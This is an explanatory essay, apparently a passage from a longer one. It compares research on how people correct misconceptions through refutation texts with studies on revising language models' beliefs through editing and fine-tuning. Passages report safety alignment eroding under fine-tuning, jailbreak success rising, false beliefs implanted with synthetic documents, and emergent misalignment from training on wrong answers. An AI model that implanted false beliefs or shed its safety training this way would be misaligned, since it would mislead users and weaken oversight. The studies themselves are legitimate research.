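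This only weakly supports Chi, and the comparison is flawed because the two edits differ in their subject as well as in the size of the jump. Cats come up in text far more often than British Shorthairs, and many more facts depend on what a cat is, so either difference could explain the result. Comparing "a cat is a kind of dog" with "a cat is a kind of plant" would have been cleaner.

Chi also described a different difficulty, in which a learner lacks the right category or doesn't see the need to switch. A language model has plenty of training text about plants, but the cat edit is hard to make because it's false and conflicts with nearly everything the model has learned about cats.

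Ge and colleagues found a more general pattern when they measured how unlikely each new claim looked to the model before the edit:

$$\text{perplexingness} = -\log P_{\text{before}}(\text{new answer} \mid \text{subject, relation})$$

On a standard set of false facts, new answers that were less likely before the edit also tended to be less likely after it. The correlation was positive for all twelve combinations, but ranged from 0.64 to a negligible 0.06. The probability of the old answer did not predict how well the edit worked.

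This result may still be compatible with the finding that popular facts are harder to edit. Ge and colleagues tested only the direct prompt, and Ma and colleagues also found little difference between popular and obscure facts on direct prompts. A reasonable reading of the two studies is that the new claim's plausibility affects whether an edit works at all, and the old fact's support affects whether the edit still works when the prompt is reworded.

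GPT-2 and GPT-J are old models, but the problem persists with better models and methods. In 2025, Slocum and colleagues found that implanted claims that contradict basic knowledge remain brittle even after training on many documents.

### How confident the learner is

In 2001 the psychologists Butterfield and Metcalfe asked people general-knowledge questions, had them rate their confidence in each answer, and told them the correct answer whenever they were wrong. On a later test, contrary to what one might expect, people had corrected more of their confident errors than their unsure ones. For example, after being told that the river through Rome is the Tiber, someone who was certain it was the Po is more likely to remember the correct answer than someone who only guessed the Po. Psychologists call this the hypercorrection effect. The usual explanation is that people are more surprised by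 the correct answer when they were confident in a wrong one, so they pay more attention to it.

van Loon, Dunlosky and colleagues (2015), in *Refutations in science texts lead to hypercorrection of misconceptions*, tested whether the effect extends to reading about science. They gave 114 Dutch eighth-graders 16 true-or-false statements about common misconceptions, such as that the brightest stars are the largest, and asked how confident they were in each answer. Half of the pupils then read refutation texts on the 16 topics. The other half read standard texts, which gave the correct explanation without mentioning the misconception. A week later the pupils answered the same statements again, along with open-ended questions.

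| Confidence in the original error | Test | Corrected after refutation texts | Corrected after standard texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | True or false | 88% | 64% |
| Low | True or false | 92% | 92% |
| High | Open-ended | 58% | 48% |
| Low | Open-ended | 77% | 73% |

On the true-or-false test, refutation texts helped a great deal with confident errors but not with unsure ones. However, pupils who read standard texts corrected 92% of their unsure errors, which left little room for improvement. The open-ended test left more room, and the advantage of refutation texts on that test did not differ reliably between confident and unsure errors.

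Despite the paper's title, van Loon and colleagues did not reproduce the original effect. In every column of their results, pupils corrected fewer of their confident errors than their unsure ones. The researchers suggest that the feedback was less striking than in the earlier experiments, which told people the right answer immediately after a mistake. The pupils read it later, within a passage, and they read a passage on every topic whether or not they had been wrong.

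Hypercorrection may not last. Butler, Fazio and Marsh (2011), in *The hypercorrection effect persists over a week, but high-confidence errors return*, asked people science questions, gave them the correct answers, and tested some of them immediately and others a week later. After a week, confident errors were still more likely to be corrected. But people who had forgotten the correct answer were more likely to repeat their original error if they had been confident in it. The surprise of being wrong seems to strengthen the memory of the correction without much weakening the memory of the error.

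Training a language model includes something a little like surprise. Suppose the model gives the right token a score z, which translates into a probability p. Training on that token changes the score in proportion to the slope of the loss:

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z} = p - 1$$

When a language model is trained on the right answer, the push on that answer's score equals one minus the probability the model gives it. If the model is confidently wrong and gives the right answer a probability of 0.01, the push is 0.99, compared with 0.5 if the probability is 0.5. Confident errors therefore produce larger updates, but they also need a larger change, so the formula doesn't imply that training will correct more of them.

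If anything, the evidence on models points the other way. Gottesman and colleagues counted how often a model's answer to each question switched between right and wrong during training. Facts whose answers had switched more often were easier to override with a sentence in the finished model's prompt. However, stability is only a rough proxy for confidence, and a sentence in the prompt is not feedback on an error. A closer parallel to the human experiments would be to train a model on the right answers to questions it got wrong, then compare how well its confident and unsure mistakes were corrected, both immediately and after further training.

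### How much training came before

Pretraining uses far more text than any later correction. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that this imbalance alone pulls a model back towards its earlier behaviour, a tendency they call elasticity.

The argument starts from data compression. A program that predicts text well can also store it compactly, because it can use short codes for likely tokens and long ones for unlikely tokens. A token with probability p needs about −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit when p is 1/2 and 10 bits when p is 1/1,024. Lowering the next-token loss and shortening the code are therefore the same task.

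A model has a limited number of weights and can't compress everything perfectly. Ji and colleagues treat it as compressing all its training data together, so that each dataset counts in proportion to its size. They then ask what happens when a small new dataset arrives. Their answer is that the fit to every earlier dataset gets worse, but much more so for the small ones:

$$F \propto |D_i| \cdot \Delta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_\theta \,\|\, P_{D_i})$$

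In this relation, |Dᵢ| is the size of an earlier dataset, and ΔD_KL is how much further the model's predictions have moved from that dataset, measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. F is the same for every dataset, just as two springs joined end to end are under the same force and the stiffer one stretches less. If the pretraining data is 10,000 times larger than the fine-tuning data, the new dataset moves the model 10,000 times further from what it learned in fine-tuning than from what it learned in pretraining.

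The derivation assumes the model fits all the datasets at once. Real training uses them in sequence, with fine-tuning last, so the relation needs experimental support.

To test for resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models and saved three successive versions during training. They then trained earlier versions on the answers of later ones, and later versions on the answers of earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons. Some gaps were large, such as 0.16 against 0.20, while the smallest was 0.1719 against 0.1721. The lower loss may reflect resistance, but it could also mean that the earlier versions wrote more predictable answers.

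To test for rebound, researchers fine-tuned models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of good behaviour, such as safe replies or positive film reviews, and then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more good examples started out better, but once the opposite training began, they declined faster and ended up worse. The decline then levelled off. The initial drop was steeper in larger models. It was also steeper with more pretraining, in a comparison of versions of one small model trained on 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens.

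These experiments concern tone and safety, and their results may not hold for a single fact. For a common misconception, the pretraining data usually contains both the myth and its refutation, so a model that reverts to its pretraining could revert to either. The second round of fine-tuning also trained the bad behaviour directly, which makes it hard to tell how much of the decline came from the model reverting to its pretraining.

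Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, avoided that last problem by fine-tuning safety-trained models on harmless instructions. They compared examples that produced large updates, because the model would have answered very differently, with examples that produced medium-sized ones. Large updates left the models closer to their pretrained versions and easier to trick into harmful replies. For one model, the success rate of these attacks rose from 2% to 18% with large updates and to 6% with medium ones.

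This fits the elasticity argument, although the evidence that large updates point specifically back towards pretraining is modest. The examples with large updates often required a very short answer from a model that usually wrote long ones, so they may have disrupted its style of answering more than its beliefs. Still, correcting confident errors also produces large updates, so the result is a reason for caution when doing so.

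In *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested whether longer pretraining makes a model worse at learning anything new. They took versions of the open model OLMo from different points in pretraining and trained them on invented facts mixed into medical abstracts. Later versions learned fewer of the invented facts and forgot more of their existing knowledge. Each layer of the model combines a large set of stored vectors, and the researchers attribute the decline to the model relying on fewer of them as pretraining goes on, which makes new facts more likely to overwrite old ones. When they made the idle vectors more active, learning and retention both improved, though not to the level of the earlier versions.

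Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found a related drawback of longer pretraining. They compared two versions of a one-billion-parameter OLMo model, one pretrained on 2.3 trillion tokens and the other on 3 trillion. The 3-trillion-token version was better before fine-tuning. After both were fine-tuned to follow instructions, it scored up to 3% lower than the other on following instructions and about 2% lower on general tests.

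Springer and colleagues added the same amount of random noise to the weights of small language models, and those with more pretraining lost more of their abilities. This suggests that longer training made the models easier to damage rather than more resistant to change. Keeping the changes small during fine-tuning reduced the damage but could also stop a model from learning the new task. A developer correcting a heavily trained model may likewise have to choose between a weak correction and one that harms other knowledge.

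They did not see this decline in a seven-billion-weight OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. But that is only about 430 tokens per weight, compared with nearly 1,900 for Llama 3 8B and around 2,500 when the smaller model began to decline. The larger OLMo model may not have trained for long enough to show the effect.

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, tested whether language models gradually lose their ability to learn. They trained models of 5 million to 314 million weights on eight languages in turn, repeating the cycle many times. After each cycle, they measured how quickly a copy of the model learned Vietnamese, which was not among the eight.

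Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found that practice with other languages at first helped the larger models learn Vietnamese faster, but every model eventually became slower at learning it. The decline began after the first cycle in the two smallest models and after the seventh in a model with 83 million weights. It began later in larger models, but the delay grew more slowly than the model's size. They also found a decline when they mixed the languages together instead of switching between them, which is closer to ordinary pretraining. Learning Vietnamese doesn't require a model to give up an existing belief, so this kind of slowdown would affect any new learning, whether or not it conflicted with an old belief.

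## Refutation texts and teaching by conflict

A teacher who knows what students wrongly believe has to decide whether to mention it. Most textbook passages leave out the wrong idea and explain only the right one. Education researchers call these expository texts, as opposed to refutation texts, which address the wrong idea first. Here are two short passages about the tossed coin, one of each kind. Both ignore air resistance.

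| Part | Refutation text | Expository text |
|---|---|---|
| States the misconception | Many people think that a coin keeps rising after a toss because a force from the throw is still pushing it up. | (none) |
| Rejects it | This is wrong. The hand stops pushing the coin when it lets go, and the coin doesn't carry the push away with it. | (none) |
| Explains the correct idea | A moving object keeps moving unless a force stops it, so the coin needs no force to keep it rising. Once it has left the hand, the only force on it is gravity. Gravity pulls it down the whole time, so it rises more and more slowly, stops for an instant and falls. | A moving object keeps moving unless a force stops it, so the coin needs no force to keep it rising. Once it has left the hand, the only force on it is gravity. Gravity pulls it down the whole time, so it rises more and more slowly, stops for an instant and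 falls. |

Both versions contain the same explanation, so if two groups of students each read a different version and scored differently on a test, the difference would come from the first two parts.

Some published examples explain much less than this. Schroeder and Kucera (2022), in *Refutation Text Facilitates Learning*, give one about the peregrine falcon, which many people believe is on the US list of endangered and threatened species. The text says that the last subspecies came off the list in 1999. Amiruddin, Winarno and colleagues (2026), in *The Refutation Text (RT) as a bridge for scientific conceptual change*, give one that corrects the belief that carbon dioxide is the only greenhouse gas people emit by listing some others. A brief correction is enough when the reader only has an outdated or incomplete fact, but a reader who stops believing in the upward force on the coin will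 still want to know why the coin keeps going up. According to *Examining the impact of text style and epistemic beliefs on conceptual change*, the main argument for refutation texts assumes that they include enough support for the new idea, such as a substantial causal explanation.

### Why mentioning the mistake might help

In 2014 the psychologists Panayiota Kendeou and Edward O'Brien published the Knowledge Revision Components framework, an account of how people revise what they know. It relies on the idea of activation, which here means how readily a memory comes to mind. This is unrelated to the activations inside a language model. The framework assumes that information stays in long-term memory once a person has stored it, and that reading about a subject brings related memories to mind without any effort to recall them.

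Suppose a student who believes in the leftover force reads the refutation text about the coin. The first sentence brings that belief to mind. The explanation follows a few lines later, while the belief is still in working memory, the small store of things a person can think about at once. The student can compare the two ideas, and the text points out the conflict between them. If the explanation makes sense, the student stores it in connection with the old belief. The next time a coin goes up, both ideas will tend to come to mind.

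The old and new ideas then compete, and the student reasons from whichever comes to mind more strongly. A causal explanation helps because it connects the correct idea to the hand letting go, the coin slowing down and the moment when it stops, so any of these can remind the student of it. A bare statement that nothing pushes the coin up connects to very little else. On this account, the student has revised the belief once the new idea reliably comes to mind more strongly than the old one, even though the old one is still in memory.

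The expository text can fail much earlier. A student might read that gravity slows the coin, take this to mean that gravity uses up the force of the throw, and finish the passage without noticing that it contradicts what they believe.

One experiment gives some support to the idea that explicitly comparing everyday and scientific ideas helps students. *Thirty years of conceptual change research in biology* (Aleknavičiūtė, Lehtinen and Södervik, 2023) describes how 195 secondary school students learned genetics from a modified refutation text that included both kinds of ideas but didn't explicitly contrast them. The text failed to produce conceptual change.

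### How much refutation texts help

Schroeder and Kucera pooled 44 comparisons, with 3,869 people in total, between a refutation text and some other way of presenting the same general information. Unless both groups get that information, a comparison can't show that mentioning the misconceptions helped. In *An extended refutation text and funny videos reduce notorious p-value misconceptions*, the control group read three pages about e-learning instead of p-values, a statistic that researchers often misinterpret, so any benefit of the refutation text could have come from reading about p-values at all.

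Studies use different tests with different scales, so a meta-analysis first converts each result to a common unit. Schroeder and Kucera used Hedges' g, which, apart from a small adjustment for sample size, is

$$g = \frac{\text{mean score with refutation text} - \text{mean score without}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}$$

Schroeder and Kucera found an average g of 0.41, which means that readers of refutation texts scored on average 0.41 standard deviations higher than the comparison group. The standard deviation measures how spread out people's scores are. On a test where it is 15 points, the advantage would be about 6 points. If scores follow a bell curve, the average reader of a refutation text did better than about 66% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if the text had no effect. This is a useful gain from adding a few sentences to a text, but many people who read the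 refutation will still score lower than many who didn't.

The advantage was no smaller in studies where the two texts were of similar length, so it doesn't seem to come just from reading more. The average was also similar whether people were tested the same day (0.39) or between eight days and a month later (0.43). But these were different studies with different readers, so they don't show how much any one group forgot.

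The average may be too high. Studies published in journals had an average effect of 0.45, while six comparisons from dissertations and theses averaged 0.11. Researchers may be less likely to publish disappointing results, so Schroeder and Kucera used a standard method to estimate what the missing studies would have added. Including those estimates reduced the average effect to 0.28, which would put the average refutation reader ahead of 61% of the comparison group. They concluded that publication bias was not a substantial concern, partly because other checks showed no sign of it. That seems a little generous, since the estimate fell by almost a third.

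A larger meta-analysis makes publication bias less of a worry. Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues (2024), in *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions*, registered their questions and methods in advance and asked researchers for unpublished work. Their analysis covered 71 articles, 18 of them unpublished, and 10,265 people. Compared with other texts, refutation texts increased accurate beliefs by 0.37 and reduced inaccurate beliefs by almost exactly as much. The average effect was slightly smaller in unpublished studies than in published ones (0.31 against 0.39), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

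The average is therefore fairly secure, but it is a poor guide to the result in a particular classroom. Danielson and colleagues calculated that a new study could plausibly find an effect on accurate beliefs anywhere between −0.53 and 1.26. A result at the bottom of that range would mean that the refutation text did noticeably worse than the plain one. None of the factors they tested, including the subject, the age of the readers, the style of the text, and the kind of test, explained the variation.

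Danielson and colleagues take this as support for Kendeou and O'Brien's framework. They reason that if refutation texts work about equally well everywhere, the cause is probably something basic, such as having both ideas in working memory at once. But they had also used the framework to predict that more cohesive texts would work better, and that refutations would help more in studies that screened out people who already had accurate beliefs. Neither prediction held up. Many of these comparisons involved few studies, so the failed predictions aren't strong evidence against the framework, but it is odd to treat them as support.

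Mason and Geller (2025), in *Overcoming Science Misconceptions*, ran an experiment that isolates the effect of refutation better than most. They asked 95 undergraduates whether six common misconceptions were true, then had each student read refutation texts about three of them and expository texts about the other three. The two versions were nearly identical, but the expository one left out the refutation in the first paragraph. The students judged the same statements again right after reading and two weeks later.

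| Students who called the misconception true | Before reading | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refutation text | 61% | 21% | 29% |
| Expository text | 66% | 40% | 45% |

Both kinds of text helped the students a lot, and including the refutation helped them more. Most of that extra benefit remained two weeks later, although the students had slipped back a little.

Mason and Geller also asked the students how surprising and how confusing they found each text. Among students who initially believed a misconception, each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale was associated with almost three times the odds of rejecting it immediately afterwards and almost twice the odds two weeks later. Confusion did not reliably predict rejection. This is evidence against the idea that conflict works by leaving learners puzzled, although a single question may be too crude to measure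 puzzlement.

The refutation texts were more surprising than the expository ones, and this explained a small part of why they worked better. Multiplying the paper's estimates suggests that surprise accounted for a little under a fifth of the immediate advantage and about an eighth of the advantage two weeks later. Even these figures may be too high, because students who notice that they were wrong will probably feel surprised and also change their answer, without the surprise causing the change. Surprise may direct attention to the correction, as in the work on confident errors described earlier, but this experiment did not measure attention.

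### How learners explain evidence away

Texts are only one way to create a conflict. A physics teacher can ask students to predict where a ball will go when it leaves a curved tube, then let them watch it roll out in a straight line. The teacher hopes that students who see their prediction fail will become dissatisfied with their theory. Posner and colleagues thought this dissatisfaction was the first condition for conceptual change.

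In *The Role of Anomalous Data in Knowledge Acquisition* (1993), the psychologists Clark Chinn and William Brewer examined why this so often fails. They described seven ways people respond to evidence that contradicts a theory. The right-hand column below gives an example of each for a student who expects the ball to keep curving.

| Response | What the student might think |
|---|---|
| Ignore the evidence | Nothing. The student doesn't give it any thought. |
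| Reject it | The tube must be faulty. |
| Exclude it from the theory | My idea is about things people throw, so tubes don't come into it. |
| Put it aside for later | There must be some explanation, but I don't know what it is. |
| Reinterpret it | It did curve, just not enough to see. |
| Change the theory slightly | A tube only gives the ball a curving push if it has several turns. |
| Change the theory | The ball goes straight because nothing is pushing it sideways any more. |

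The teacher wants only the last of these responses. The student described earlier, who programmed her ideas about gravity into a computer, changed her theory slightly several times but never questioned its main assumption.

Chinn and Brewer pointed out that scientists also respond in all these ways, often sensibly. If a school experiment appears to contradict the conservation of energy, the equipment is much more likely to be faulty than the law is to be wrong. They advised teachers to prepare for these responses by using evidence that students will find credible, presenting several lines of evidence, and having a good alternative theory ready. A teacher using the curved tube might let students inspect it and try it, repeat the test with a ball on a string, and only then explain why both balls go straight.

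A refutation text removes some of these ways to avoid the conflict, because readers will find it hard to miss a conflict stated in the second sentence. But they can still decide that the writer is wrong, or that the misconception described is a cruder version of what they think.

### Conflict, analogies and new categories

Some educators prefer to start with a bridging analogy rather than a conflict. The analogy begins with something the student already understands correctly. The physics educator John Clement used this approach with students who didn't believe that a table pushes up on a book but did accept that a spring pushes back when a hand presses down on it. The teacher would move from the spring to a book on thick foam, then to a book on a thin, flexible board, and finally to the table, which also bends very slightly. This fits diSessa's view of misconceptions, since the student keeps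 a good intuition and learns to apply it more widely.

Another alternative is Chi's category training, in which the teacher would introduce leaderless processes, such as the V of geese, before teaching diffusion.

Pacaci and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of conceptual change strategies in science education*, pooled 218 studies of these three approaches, with 18,051 students. The average effect was 1.10, a very large effect that would put the average student taught in one of these ways ahead of about 86% of the comparison group. But this figure combines all three approaches, so it doesn't show which works best.

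Aleknavičiūtė and colleagues pooled 33 studies, all in biology, that compared conceptual change teaching with traditional teaching, and found an average effect of 0.75. The average was 0.81 for refutation texts, 0.78 for hands-on activities and 0.65 for analogies, but these figures are too uncertain to rank the methods. The average for analogies came from only five studies, and the true figure could easily be as low as 0.2 or as high as 1.1.

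The topic seemed to matter more. Lessons on the circulatory system had an average effect of 1.68, compared with 0.70 for evolution and 0.51 for photosynthesis. Aleknavičiūtė and colleagues suggest that Chi's theory explains this, because students can correct a mistaken model of blood flow without learning a new category, but need one to understand evolution. This is reasonable, but only three of the studies were about circulation. Genetics, a difficult subject, had an effect of 1.32, also from three studies.

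### Why the larger averages are hard to trust

An effect of 1.10 is almost three times what the two meta-analyses of refutation texts found. Different control groups explain some of the gap. In the refutation studies, the control group usually read the same correct explanation, so the studies measured only what the refutation added. The biology studies compared new courses with traditional teaching, and a new course may differ from that in many ways, including its length, its materials, and the teacher's enthusiasm.

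The size of the studies is a bigger worry. When Aleknavičiūtė and colleagues sorted the biology studies by number of students, the effect shrank steadily as the studies got larger.

| Students in the study | Number of studies | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 60 | 10 | 1.10 |
| 61 to 120 | 15 | 0.75 |
| More than 120 | 8 | 0.27 |

Selective publication can produce this pattern. Journals prefer statistically significant results, and a small study can only get one if it finds a large effect. For two equal groups with N students in total, the smallest effect that counts as significant is roughly

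$$g_{\min} \approx 1.96 \times \frac{2}{\sqrt{N}}$$

This comes to about 0.5 for 60 students and 0.2 for 400. If small studies that fall short of 0.5 go unpublished, the published ones will make the teaching seem much more effective than it is. Aleknavičiūtė and colleagues found other evidence of publication bias and say that the true average is probably somewhat lower than 0.75.

There could also be an innocent explanation, which is that a researcher who teaches a single class of 25 can give each student a lot of attention, and that may really work better than sending materials to ten schools. But the figure of 0.27 from the largest studies is probably a better guide to what an ordinary school could expect. The studies pooled by Pacaci and colleagues averaged only about 83 students each, so the same caution applies to their figure of 1.10.

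Many of the studies also couldn't show that anyone's ideas had changed. Aleknavičiūtė and colleagues reviewed 96 articles before choosing the 33 for their meta-analysis. Nearly half had no control group, and only 16% tested students again after a delay. In 39% of them, the test measured whether students had gained knowledge but couldn't show whether they had reorganised it. A student could do well on such a test about photosynthesis by remembering that plants take in carbon dioxide, while still believing that plants get their food from the soil.

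Studies with tests of reorganised knowledge found larger effects on average, 0.83 against 0.53, even though that kind of learning is harder. The difference could be due to chance. Aleknavičiūtė and colleagues suggest that these tests were closer to what the lessons had covered. That would make them better at detecting a change in the particular misconception, but some students may have learned what to say about that misconception and little else.

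The format of a question can change the result. In *Investigating epistemic emotions experienced while reading refutation texts*, people who read refutations did no better than other readers on true-or-false questions but gave clearly better explanations in their own words. The Dutch eighth-graders described earlier, however, showed a large benefit on true-or-false questions, at least for their confident errors. Schroeder and Kucera found no reliable difference between formats across all their studies. So a true-or-false test can miss an improvement in understanding, but it doesn't always.

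A few researchers have looked at what people do after reading a refutation. *Optimizing self-organized study orders* reports a preregistered experiment on how students choose to study. People usually learn to tell categories apart better by mixing them, for example by alternating between paintings by different artists, but many think it's best to study one category at a time. One group of participants received refutations of such beliefs, along with prompts to think about their own learning, and went on to use better study strategies. A later task replaced the paintings with bird species to test whether the change carried over to new material. Because the group received the refutations and prompts together, the experiment can't show how much the refutations contributed.

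Combining such different measures into one average is controversial. In the neighbouring field of misinformation about science, *Reply to corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2026) defends the practice on the grounds that combining different measures is the whole purpose of meta-analysis. It also separates the effect of a correction from the persistence of the misinformation, which helps in interpreting results like Mason and Geller's. Their refutation texts cut belief in the misconceptions by about half over two weeks, but 29% of answers still endorsed them.

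### Does repeating a myth strengthen it?

A refutation text has to repeat the misconception, and for years many researchers worried that this could cause a backfire effect, in which a correction leaves people believing the false claim more than before. Danielson and colleagues describe three ways this might happen. The reader may remember the familiar claim and forget that it was false. A long list of counterarguments may be so complicated that the simple myth seems more appealing. Or the reader may argue against the correction because it threatens something they care about, such as a religious or political identity.

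The best-known evidence that corrections can backfire came from politics. In 2010 Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that some conservative Americans became more convinced that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction after reading a correction that said it had not. But Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people and found no reliable backfire effect, even though they had chosen issues on which people were likely to resist correction. Danielson and colleagues also found no sign of widespread backfire in their meta-analysis, and note that earlier reviewers had come to see such effects as rare and small.

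The meta-analyses of refutation texts are a weaker test of backfire than they may seem. They compare people who read a refutation with people who read a plain explanation, so a negative result wouldn't show that anyone's belief in the myth had grown, since it might only have fallen less. The important comparison for backfire is with what the same people believed before, or with people who read nothing on the subject. Mason and Geller's experiment does include the earlier beliefs, and the drop from 61% to 29% is the opposite of a general backfire. The average could still hide a few students who rejected a misconception at first and accepted it after reading about it, because it would fall as long as more students moved the other way.

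Readers who have never heard of the myth have no old belief to bring to mind, so the refutation can't help them in the way Kendeou and O'Brien describe. It may prepare them for meeting the claim later (psychologists call this prebunking), but it also introduces them to a false idea. Danielson and colleagues suggest concentrating on accurate knowledge when students know little about a subject, and confronting misconceptions when they are harmful or stand in the way of understanding. In either case, they don't recommend teaching science through texts alone. A teacher who finds that half the class has drawn an upward force on the coin could use a refutation text to start a discussion, and would then hear which students had explained the text away and kept their misconception.

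## Training a model on text that contradicts what it believes

A refutation text works partly by making readers notice that two ideas conflict. Training a model on the same text makes it better at predicting that text, but a model can predict a passage that contains two conflicting claims without determining which is true.

### What the loss rewards in a refutation

Take a short refutation of the coin misconception: "Many people think that a force from the throw keeps the coin rising. This is wrong. Only gravity acts on it." Call the myth m, the rejection r and the correct idea c. Leaving out the opening words, the next-token loss on this passage is proportional to

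$$-\log p(m \mid \text{“Many people think that”}) \;-\; \log p(r \mid \ldots, m) \;-\; \log p(c \mid \ldots, m, r)$$

Training lowers all three terms by making the myth more likely after "Many people think that", the rejection more likely after the myth, and the correct idea more likely after the rejection. A model that learned exactly this would have learned something true, since many people do believe the myth. But the formula doesn't mark c as the claim to use when someone asks why the coin rises. Whether the model uses c then depends on how the new weights affect its answer when the words "Many people think that" are absent, which the loss on this passage doesn't measure.

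One possible remedy is to change the loss. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) describes a method that lets a model read unwanted text in training without learning to write it. In the simplest version, the loss becomes

$$L = -\sum_{i} (1 - l_i)\,\log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

where lᵢ is 1 for tokens that a classifier has marked as high-risk and 0 for the rest. The marked tokens add nothing to the loss, but the model still uses them as context for the tokens that follow. If a developer marked the myth in the coin text, the model would practise writing "This is wrong" after the myth without practising the myth. The method was designed for dangerous material, though, and using it on misconceptions would require someone to find and mark them first.

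### Labelling a claim as false

To test whether warning labels affect what a model learns, Slocum and colleagues added them to the documents they used to implant false claims. The shortest warning said that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer one summarised the claim and pointed out which parts were false. Another called the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan".

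The warnings weakened belief only in the most blatantly false claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They made little or no difference to belief in more plausible ones, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. Yet the models easily spotted the warnings when asked whether the documents were trustworthy. Either they didn't use this ability during training, or using it had little effect on what they learned.

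After the warning, these documents presented the claim as true for around 500 tokens, so they were not refutation texts. The result shows that a warning has little effect when a long document contradicts it, so a real refutation might still work better.

### Model immunization

Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, propose a training method that resembles refutation. Developers would collect claims that fact-checkers have found false, store them separately from the ordinary training data, and pair each with a correction. These pairs would make up 5–10% of the fine-tuning tokens, and the rest would be ordinary truthful text. The method is modeled on vaccination, in which a small, weakened dose of a pathogen prepares the body to fight the disease.

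In a small demonstration, fine-tuning GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights) on 500 false statements with short rebuttals raised its truthfulness score from about 60% to 78%, while its accuracy on general factual questions fell from 85% to 84%. In later tests on several newer but still small models, the benefit levelled off once the false material passed 10% of the data. At 20%, scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 1.9 points.

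The gain over the original model doesn't show that the falsehoods helped, because the rebuttals contain correct information and might have produced the same gain alone. Expository text likewise teaches many readers without mentioning the myth. Raza and colleagues call their case mainly conceptual, and warn that a model trained this way might refuse to discuss vaccines at all because so many false claims mention them.

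A related experiment had a better control. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied models that can take actions, such as making a payment, and that receive false notices requesting those actions. They fine-tuned two models on 249 false notices paired with refusals and 249 genuine notices paired with the right action. The control models received the same amount of training, but only on genuine notices. The researchers then tested the models on real scams and false claims that were not in the training data.

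The training reduced harmful actions when the model first had to rate how credible a notice was. Without that step, the reduction was smaller, and for one of the two models it varied between training runs. The rating also made models with no special training more careful. Across five of them, harmful actions were on average 15 percentage points more common without it. So the trained models had learned to resist false notices, but they partly relied on being reminded to judge them.

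### Learning which sources to use

Nothing in Slocum and colleagues' training taught the models that a warning matters. A label might have more effect if the model had already learned from other examples what the label indicates about the text that follows. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) tested this in two stages.

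1. They took facts about famous people and replaced each name with a random string, so that Cleopatra might become "xyz". They then fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion weights on definitions ("xyz is Cleopatra") and on separate questions and answers about the same strings ("What did xyz do? Queen"). Each definition began with one of two random tags, which stood for two sources. Definitions from the first source always agreed with the answers, and definitions from the second never did.
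2. They fine-tuned the model on definitions of new strings, with the same two tags but no questions or answers. This time the definitions from both sources were correct. They then asked the model questions about the new strings.

The model answered better when the definition came from the source that had been reliable in the first stage. The difference was small but held up over 20 repetitions of the experiment. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text without being designed to.

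The model made more use of one kind of definition than the other, even though its training losses on the two were almost identical. The loss argument above leaves open how much a model will use text it has learned to predict, and favoring that kind of definition was sensible here.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest a mechanism based on how training on one example also changes the model's answers to others. They compared the weight changes that training on a definition would produce with those from training on questions about the same string. The changes were more alike when the definition came from the reliable source, so learning such a definition also moves the model towards the right answers. The researchers don't know why this happens. Another possibility is that the model stores the two sources' definitions in different places and learns to draw on only one.

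They also tried replacing the tags with plain English, skipping the first stage and training a model on definitions that used either "is" or "is not". The model made more use of the "is" statements when asked directly who a string referred to, but not when asked about that person's life, such as which country they lived in. This is only a side experiment, but it suggests that a denial can change the model's direct answer without changing its inferences, which would be a serious weakness in a refutation.

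It isn't clear how far the result on sources applies outside the experiment. The data were artificial, and the effect depended on the order of the words in a definition. In one test, the model did better with a new tag than with the reliable one, which the researchers couldn't explain. Perhaps the model had mainly learned to discount the bad source. Slocum and colleagues found that the model came to believe the same things whether their documents named famous people and institutions, invented ones or none. But those people and institutions had no record of being right or wrong within the experiment, so the two findings don't contradict each other.

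### Training on answers the model doesn't believe

A developer can train a model on the new answer alone, leaving out the myth, but the model may then give that answer without believing it. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) found that this can affect the model's behavior on unrelated matters.

Their study builds on a 2025 discovery by Jan Betley and colleagues that fine-tuning a model on harmful material in one narrow area can make it give harmful or otherwise objectionable answers on other subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues wanted to know whether training on false but harmless answers could have the same effect.

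The researchers used four subjects: arithmetic word problems, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. They had a model write a wrong answer to each question, then rewrite it three times, making it more wrong each time. A second model scored all the answers for wrongness from 1 to 10, and the researchers sorted them into five levels. The examples below come from a smaller model they also tested.

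| Level | Where is the Eiffel Tower? | What is 90% of half of 240? (correct answer: 108) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Madrid | 110, after a slip in the last step |
| 3 | London | 324, after misreading one of the quantities |
| 5 | Floating in the Gulf of Mexico | 240, after misreading two quantities and getting the multiplication wrong |

The scale is rough, since it's hard to see why London is more wrong than Madrid. But the top level is clearly absurd, and training a model to believe it will be much harder.

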